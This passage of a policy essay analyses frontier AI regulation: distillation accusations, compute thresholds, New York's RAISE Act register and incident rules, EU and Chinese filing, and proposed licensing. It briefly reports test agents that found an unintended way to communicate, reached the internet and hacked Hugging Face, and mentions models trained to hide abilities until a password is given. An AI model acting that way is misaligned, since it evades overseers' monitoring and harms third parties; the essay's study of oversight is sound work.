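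The argument intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The article also describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Distillation could explain this, but so could training on Claude's answers from public web pages, and the finding doesn't measure how much K3 gained from any distillation.

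Moonshot denied the claim. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, attributed K3's performance to original changes in the model's architecture. It also reports that Dean Ball, co-author of the entity-based proposal and by then a strategist at OpenAI, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. Ball was criticising K3 at the time, so his concession carries some weight. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the distillation claims.

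In September three American security agencies sided with the developers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

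The advisory lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have had later versions in mind, but they do not say so.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. It described distillation as a neutral and common technique and accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers had disclosed using it on Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses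 top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Some Chinese developers probably trained on American models' outputs, since Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies all describe it and the Chinese ministry defends the practice as normal. How much it helped is unclear, because the accusers count accounts, exchanges and tokens, which don't measure how much capability a student model gained. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and the agencies speak for a rival government.

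Regulators would find it hard to check declarations of distillation, because the student model's developer would have to make them while the teacher model's developer holds most of the evidence. Purchased data makes this harder, since a developer that buys conversations may not know which model generated them. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) also describes buying third-party conversations as harder to stop than direct extraction.

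### More computation at the time of use

A model also uses compute each time it answers, called inference compute. A developer or user can increase it, for instance by letting the model reason longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Neither Biden's order nor the EU's threshold counts this compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. Within certain limits, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform roughly like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, they think 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

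Every answer needs the extra compute, so a company serving millions of customers would soon spend less by training a larger model. But using more compute per answer is attractive to someone with only a few hard problems, such as a person who wants one working cyberattack. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a model with 400 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. A hundred answers, each using a thousand times as much compute, take 8 × 10^19, about two millionths of a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

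Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators consider inference compute when they calculate thresholds. This is hard to do in a rule that applies before training ends, because nobody yet knows how users will run the model. The developer of an open-weight model may never find out. A duty to test the model with a generous inference budget would be easier to apply. The 2025 text of New York's Act came close to imposing one by requiring large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could run a model "with increased computational resources" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The replacement text requires a more general description of how a developer assesses dangerous capabilities. Under either text, the duty applies only to models that the law already covers.

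### How a fixed line ages

Even if a law closed all these gaps, developers would keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{r^t}.$$

Take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. The rates in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on them.

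| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 15 months |
| Sixteenfold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | about 10 months |

At the slowest of these rates, a developer could reproduce the capability two years later with a model whose training compute falls below New York's threshold and barely exceeds the EU's. At the sixteenfold rate, the model would use less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Moonshot claims that structural changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor K2, which is slightly less than one year's improvement at the threefold rate, but this is a company's account of a single product. Some of the yearly fall in required compute may also come from distillation and better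 fine-tuning, so multiplying these rates by the reductions from those techniques could count some of the same gains twice.

Officials have to keep raising the compute threshold to keep the list of developers short, but they would have to lower it by a factor of three or more each year to keep covering a fixed danger, so no single threshold can do both. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and the largest training run keeps growing at Epoch's figure of 4.6-fold a year, a capability that needs the world's largest run today would, in two years, need about 1/190 of the compute used in the largest run at that time.

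Legislators have tried two ways of keeping compute thresholds current. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. New York's law only lets the office in charge recommend changes to the legislature, in yearly reports that begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when the law took effect would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP by the first report.

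An early draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model, whatever its training compute, that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped this clause. It would have tracked risk better than a fixed compute threshold does, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance rather than calculate its training compute, and they would have had good reason to underestimate it.

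Sara Hooker criticizes compute thresholds for ignoring many improvements that raise a model's performance without adding to its training compute. The estimates for distillation and inference support her. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the threshold as a first filter before closer examination. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take the same view in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would base decisions about extra safety measures mainly on capability tests.

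This defence answers only half of the criticism. A second test can clear a harmless model that the filter flagged by mistake, but it cannot catch a dangerous model that the filter missed, because nobody sends that model to be tested. The filter therefore works for the narrower purpose of giving officials early notice of the largest training runs, where new capabilities are most likely to appear first, but it cannot contain a capability that already exists. Clauses on derivatives and distillation would cover some more models from companies that officials can find. For other models, a compute total below the threshold is no evidence of safety.

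## What a register collects and what it allows

A developer above New York's compute and revenue thresholds must file a statement about itself with the state before working on a frontier model there. The state cannot refuse a truthful statement, so this is a register, not a licence. The rules are in section 1428 of the General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). They take effect on 1 January 2027 with the rest of the RAISE Act.

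### The disclosure statement

Under the opening provision of Section 1428, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" wholly or partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the register's costs. A developer only has to file and pay to comply, although the provision sounds like a licensing rule.

The duty applies only to frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that this category excludes companies that only use or host other developers' models, or build applications on them. Customers in New York therefore have no legal reason to ask for proof of registration, whereas they would have had one under the registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed.

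The statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners, under rules that differ for private and publicly traded companies;
- a first, second and third contact, so that someone is responsible for answering questions from the office or other government bodies.

A privately held company has to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did at any time in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50 percent or more. The register would therefore show a foreign fund's 6 percent stake in a private laboratory but not the same stake in a publicly traded competitor. This is odd if officials want to know who might gain influence over a dangerous technology. Ordinary securities filings may fill part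 of the gap for American companies.

None of the listed items concerns a model, so the developer does not have to give a model's name, training compute, abilities or the location of its weights. President Biden's 2023 order and Hadfield and colleagues both asked for much of this. An official reading a New York file would learn whom to contact at a company, but not how many frontier models it had. The office could perhaps ask for more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office".

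A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. Since the statement doesn't cover training, a registered company could start a run ten times larger than its last one without having to update it. The register would show a sale of the model but not theft or publication of the weights, since these leave ownership unchanged, even though they are the more likely ways for a capability to spread.

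### Costs, the public list and penalties

Registered companies pay all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. The Department of Financial Services divides these costs among them in "pro rata shares", though section 1428 does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the system cost $6 million a year and six companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million. A seventh company would reduce each share to about $857,000. Registered companies therefore have a small financial reason to report a competitor that has not registered.

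The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Customers, journalists and competitors can then see who is on the register.

A company that does not file, or does not correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. It also owes an amount equal to its unpaid share of the costs, so it saves nothing by not filing if officials find it. Over a full year, the penalty comes to $365,000, about 0.07 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. That is a small share, but it doesn't settle whether the penalty would change what companies do.

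The penalty clause may also cause trouble because it applies to a person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model". Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, which contains the Act's definitions, defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model". A court would probably read the phrase as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

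The attorney general can seek larger penalties from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, Public.Law, 2026). Violations include failing to "publish or transmit" a document the Act requires, report an incident, or follow the company's own published safety framework. A missing disclosure statement might count as a failure to transmit, in which case refusing to register could cost far more than $1,000 a day. According to The Paypers, a spokesperson said the state could act against companies that do not register but declined to explain how.

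All of these remedies are monetary. Neither section lets the office order a company to stop training or withdraw a model. According to PYMNTS, an earlier version of the Act prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act dropped that clause. Even that clause did not require advance permission, since the developer would have judged the risk first and the state could have challenged the judgment later.

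### Incident reports

All frontier developers, including the smaller ones that do not register, must report critical safety incidents to the same office. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

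The first report can be short, giving the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer can amend it later. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. California gives its developers 15 days to report an incident.

How much the office hears depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four events:

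- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

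A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

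The definition's weakest part for nonproliferation is its treatment of stolen weights. Under the first item, stealing the weights of even the world's most capable model would not be a reportable incident until someone was hurt. By then the thief could have passed on any number of copies. A register meant to limit the spread of dangerous models would require developers to report the theft itself.

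An attack in July 2026 raises similar doubts about the other items. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. According to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), the agents found an unintended way to communicate, got access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a similar attack injured nobody and caused much less than $1 billion in damage, probably only the item on deception would apply. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived their developer and whether the test was designed to provoke that behaviour. The developer might therefore not have to report the kind of event that made New York's law look urgent.

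### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

The office could also learn of such events from summaries that large developers must submit every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts. These summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of their frontier models. Narayan notes that laboratories sometimes run internal models with fewer safeguards than their public ones.

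The summaries arrive more slowly than incident reports. The department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of the quarter, as the National Law Review notes, so the office might not receive the summary of an assessment from early July until 30 October, almost four months later.

The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, but it can't easily avoid the duty by assessing nothing. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires each large developer to publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses the risks of internal use. If a company promises in its framework to do an assessment before it uses a new model widely, skipping that assessment is a violation. The quality of the summaries still depends on how much the company chose to promise.

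The office must restrict access to reports on internal use. Incident reports and risk assessments are exempt from New York's public records law. Officials can pass them to other government bodies, and Narayan suggests that states could exchange them securely through a platform that financial regulators already use. The public will see only anonymous, aggregated information about incidents in the office's yearly reports. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to describe an embarrassing event, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the office responds sensibly.

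The incident reports do not depend on the register, since California receives them without one and New York receives them from developers too small to register. The register is more useful for the quarterly summaries, because an official with a list of large developers can see in a few minutes which company has not sent its summary. An auditor could use the same list to choose companies to examine. Illinois requires independent compliance audits from the start of 2027, but New York does not.

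### Who runs the register

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, runs the register. It opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That gave developers a little over seven weeks before the 1 January 2027 deadline.

The office's duty to publish the list of registered companies begins on the same day as the companies' duty to file, so the public can't tell from a company's absence in November or December whether it has complied. The list becomes informative in January, when readers would notice if a well-known company were missing.

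Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September, seven weeks before the portal opened (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. A few people can run a register of perhaps a dozen companies, but checking whether a quarterly summary fairly describes an unreleased model is much harder and requires people who understand how developers train and test such models.

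Outside help may cover some of that. A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the Act. EconoTimes reported the next day that the unit was still hiring. DIGIT can charge its costs to the companies it registers, so its budget need not stay small, but it may have difficulty hiring experts whom those companies also want.

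The federal government could still challenge the register. President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. The White House told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. Under the Act, if a federal incident-reporting rule is at least as strict as New York's, DIGIT may let developers follow that rule and send the state copies of their reports.

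### European notification and Chinese filing

Unlike New York, which records companies, the European Union records models. A developer must notify the Commission of each new model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It has two weeks to do so, and that period can begin before training does because the developer can calculate a run's compute beforehand. The Commission would therefore learn of a much larger training run at a company it already knew, which New York's disclosure statement would not reveal.

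Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its provider has not reported it, but only if the Commission learns of the model. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ignoring the exchange rate, New York's penalty of $1,000 a day would take about 41 years to reach €15 million.

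China's procedure is called a filing but works partly as a licence. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials review the service before it appears on the published list, and a provider that does not satisfy them cannot properly launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year.

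Much of the Chinese review concerns what a service tells the public, including about politics. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they can miss a dangerous model that a laboratory keeps for itself. They also cover many services that are far from the frontier, so the 302 filings do not show how many Chinese companies could build a frontier model.

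| | New York | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials record | a large developer and its owners | a model above 10^25 FLOP | a public generative AI service |
| When the duty applies | before the developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model | within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | before public launch |
| Can officials refuse the entry? | no | no | in practice, yes |
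| Does it cover unreleased models? | the company, but not each model | yes | no |

Considered only as a register, the European design is the best of the three for nonproliferation because it notifies officials of a particular model while the developer can still protect the weights. New York's design adds contact and ownership details. A legislature could require both sets of information on a single form with little extra burden on developers.

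### Whether a list is more than paperwork

One objection to New York's register is that it is only paperwork. The companies it covers are among the best known in the world, and officials can find their addresses online. A company that files an accurate statement can still train a dangerous model. The register also imposes modest costs, and politicians can cite it as evidence that they have acted.

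Supporters reply that the register is a beginning. When Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, its sponsor Alex Bores said that it "sets the stage for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Some of that action would not need a new statute, because the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows DIGIT to consider further reporting duties, such as requiring developers to send their safety frameworks to the office as well as publish them.

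Proposals for stronger powers already exist. Hochul has said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch". A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their AI systems. Having three contacts at the company would help an official who needed a shutdown in the middle of the night.

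The reply is weaker than it appears, because an official could list the leading developers from memory. The five companies that agreed to federal testing did so without a register. But a list from memory would lack the companies' own admission that the law covers them. All of New York's duties for large developers depend on training compute, which outsiders often cannot measure. A company that registers has in effect conceded that it is above the threshold, and would struggle to deny this after an incident. Listing the developers from memory will also become harder if the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows as fast as Epoch projects.

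The paperwork objection is strongest for companies that do not register. Section 1428 gives DIGIT no right to inspect data centres or to ask cloud companies about their customers, so New York relies on news reports, competitors and insiders to find them. Biden's order provided a partial cross-check by requiring the owners of large computing clusters to report separately from developers. In September, the New York attorney general's office issued an alert about a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. The portal may prove a better source of leads than the register.

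Even with a good lead, the state may be unable to prove that a company should have registered. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, says that it used 0.9 × 10^26, and does not register. Its accounts would prove the revenue, but the gap between the two compute figures is smaller than the average error in Epoch's estimates from test scores. To prove that the company had to register, the state would need its training records or a witness from inside.

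## How a licence sets conditions, approves and refuses

Under a register, officials have to prove that a company broke the rules. A licence shifts the burden of proof to the applicant, which must first convince a regulator that its model is safe enough. American drug makers have had to do something similar since 1938. The year before, a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts the case and sets out a licensing system for AI, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft.

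### From application to withdrawal

The scheme puts a hypothetical Federal AI Administration in charge of models that developers plan to train with more than 10^26 FLOP. The process has five phases, and the developer needs the agency's approval to move from each phase to the next.

In the first phase, the developer discusses its ideas informally with the agency and reports how much compute it plans to use. A model below the threshold normally needs no further approval. Officials could still choose to review a model just below the threshold, or one whose unusual design makes its abilities hard to predict.

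A larger model goes to a board of officials and independent experts, and the developer applies for permission to train it. The application contains:

- the model's design, training data and planned uses;
- a timetable showing how much compute each stage of training will take;
- forecasts of the model's test scores at several points during training, with margins of error;
- the safety measures that will apply during training;
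- the security of the data centres, staff accounts and software involved.

The agency can check the forecasts while the model is still being trained. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will solve 40 to 50 percent of a set of hacking problems a third of the way through training. If the model solves 70 percent, the developer has to revise its later forecasts, and the agency can demand stronger security. The agency can pause the training run in an extreme case, such as when the model already matches the best in the world at that point and is still improving quickly. This gives developers a reason to forecast honestly, since forecasting too high brings expensive security requirements and forecasting too low risks a pause.

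During the months of training, the agency lists requirements for the finished model, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The FAA starts from standard rules, such as one requiring emergency lighting to last at least ten minutes after a landing, and adds special conditions for unusual aircraft designs. It added 32 for the Airbus A380.

After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results. Officials have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the experiments, ideally without telling the developer which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can still offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower permission. A model that is not safe enough for the public might qualify for use by a few vetted companies.

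The licence states where and how the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. In the last phase, the agency inspects the developer, the developer reports incidents, and both test the model again as people find new ways to get more out of it. If the developer breaks the conditions, the agency can fine it or suspend or revoke the approval.

Under this scheme, a developer cannot release a model until the agency approves it. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless officials objected. Congress replaced that rule in 1962 and gave officials 180 days to decide. Automatic approval protects developers from delays, but it could let a dangerous model through if an understaffed agency fell behind. If the developer then published the weights, nobody could correct the mistake.

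The list of requirements is the scheme's weakest part, and *Certified Safe* ranks it among the hardest problems. Aviation officials know from decades of accidents what can go wrong with an aircraft. They can limit the expected casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. A list of requirements for AI may therefore omit the most serious danger.

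Even a complete list would leave some doubt. One proposal would give each safety claim a probability, such as 99.7 percent, and combine them. If a licence rested on 40 such claims and the errors were independent, the chance that all 40 were true would be

$$0.997^{40} \approx 0.89.$$

The regulator would have about an 11 percent chance of approving a model that fails at least one requirement. It could instead ask the developer to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This would avoid false precision but give officials more discretion over what to approve.

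### Firm or model, training or release

A licence can cover a whole firm, as in banking, or a single design, as with aircraft. For AI, licensing the firm suits conditions that apply to everything it trains, such as checks on staff. Licensing the model suits decisions about release, because the same company can own a harmless translation model and one that excels at hacking. *Certified Safe* proposes licensing models but letting data centres earn a separate security certificate in advance.

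The choice between licensing a developer and licensing each of its models also affects whether a threat to withdraw a licence is believable. Officials might hesitate to revoke a large developer's only licence, because millions of customers could lose products that had nothing to do with the violation. Withdrawing permission for one model is less drastic. But if a company repeatedly lies to officials, a licence for the firm is the better tool, because the problem lies with the company.

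The case for requiring permission before training is that a model can be stolen before its release or used inside the company. A licence required only for public release would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the agents that hacked into Hugging Face.

*Certified Safe* allows for a law that at first requires permission only to release a model, and later also to train one, once models become more attractive to thieves. For nonproliferation this is the wrong order, because it leaves the weights without mandatory protection during the months of training and testing. Its practical advantage is that officials can test a finished model, whereas before training they can only predict its abilities.

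After the agency permits training, a developer or its engineers could still evade review. Engineers could copy the trained model and use it secretly while the agency was still reviewing it. A developer could also submit one model and deploy another, or train a model to hide its abilities until someone enters a password. *Certified Safe* argues that detecting such tricks needs much more research, and recommends protecting employees who report them.

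### Conditions that keep a capability from spreading

Many possible licence conditions have little to do with proliferation. A regulator might require a low score on a test for social bias, for example, which could be worthwhile but would not stop anyone from stealing or copying the model. Conditions on security, open release and users address proliferation directly.

A security condition could grade data centres by the attackers they can withstand and allow developers to train the most capable models only in those with the highest grade. It should also cover staff accounts and every other place where the developer keeps the weights. RAND research cited in *Certified Safe* found that even large investments might not stop the best-equipped states. A strict regulator could then have to choose between refusing all the most advanced training runs and accepting that a foreign government may steal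 the results. The condition is more promising against criminals and less capable states.

A limit on open release would forbid a developer to publish a model's weights but let it serve customers from its own computers, where a regulator could still have the model switched off. *Certified Safe* proposes testing each model under the conditions of its planned release, so officials should fine-tune a proposed open-weight model to see what it can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

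Vetting users means checking who they are and, for the most dangerous abilities, serving only approved organisations. Ordinary checks can fail, as Anthropic's allegation about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests. A short approved list is harder to get around, but it leaves nearly everyone without access to the model. In June 2026 the US government required such a list for one company's model and asked another company to start with a small group.

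### The restrictions of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that, under the order's voluntary framework, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release and work with the government to choose trusted partners for early use. The order says nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

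The following week, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes Fable as a limited version of Mythos 5, a more advanced model that Anthropic had offered to only a few users because of its hacking abilities. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not separate them from other users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. AP had reported the shutdown by 10:36 that evening.

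Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence for certain transactions. It has often sent these letters about chip equipment bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies and one over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. The letter treated remote use of a model as an export, although Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was still before Congress. One of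 Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

The facts behind the order are still disputed. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Anthropic replied that the same method worked on models already on the market for months. Hoefer (2026) adds in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a security researcher who saw the work described it as defensive research. According to another account, from a single source, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with it.

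On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 was the more capable model but came back first, presumably because officials could list its users, while Fable 5 was for the general public.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, also to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes an 8 July report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

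Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes his letter, which says that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models. Anthropic accepted these lasting conditions in the same month that the president disclaimed any power to impose a licence.

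The episode is strong evidence that a government can reach a known developer quickly. A single letter took two leading models offline in about five hours, and OpenAI held back its launch after a request. Neither case required a new statute or an inspection.

The evidence that the restrictions reduced any danger is much weaker. Fable had already been public for days, and other models may have had the same weakness. The order also cut off American users whom it did not mention. Most importantly for nonproliferation, the order worked because Anthropic still controlled the only authorised copies, and the company could not have cut off access if it had published Fable's weights.

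### Secret criteria and political favour

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. The government did not publish its letter to Anthropic or its framework for testing frontier models, which it reportedly finished in early August. Developers therefore can't know in advance what standard their models have to meet, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

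The think tank also fears political favouritism. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a supply chain risk, so critics could suspect that the June order was retaliation. A president could give his own party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or delay a competitor of a company in which his family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but they are still a serious objection to the system because secrecy would make them hard to discover.

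Commerce gave no public explanation at first, so the government's case has to be inferred mainly from its letters and the circumstances. Officials worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the models, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis. The government needed to act faster than Congress can legislate, and publishing the details of a working attack could have helped other attackers. The government lifted the controls after eighteen days. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

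OpenAI had signed a contract with the Defense Department and still had to delay its launch, which also counts against the idea that the administration simply wanted to punish Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, so the cases don't prove equal treatment.

The security argument justifies keeping a particular attack secret, but not hiding the rules for a decision, the deadline or the way to appeal. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce could publish a temporary export-control category once it had identified the technical features that concerned it. This would give every developer the same notice. Hoefer warns that without published rules, a series of individual orders can gradually become a system that nobody has openly debated.

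The companies were open to some government power. Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Both companies would benefit from predictable rules, but so would their competitors and customers.

### Who could block a model under the bills in Congress

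Most of the processes that members of Congress have proposed are less than a full licence. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would ban those that did not from deploying their models. A developer that deployed anyway would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer that did everything the programme required could release a model even after bad test results. The senators' 2023 framework went further and proposed a licence.

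The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers over frontier models. Trahan revised the bill on 19 November 2026. Under the July version, the Secretary could suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The definition of catastrophic risk uses the same casualty and damage figures as New York's.

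A provisional order could rest on a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. These rules address much of the criticism of June's restrictions.

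The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the order against Anthropic, because Commerce based it on the danger that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. An administration that disliked the new safeguards could try the same argument.

The Secretary also needs to learn of a danger in time to act. Developers would publish a report before or when they deploy a model. If a company published its weights and its report together, any later order would come too late. The bill reduces this problem only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI-related development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a government-licensed private assessor with access to its records at any time. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic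 risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

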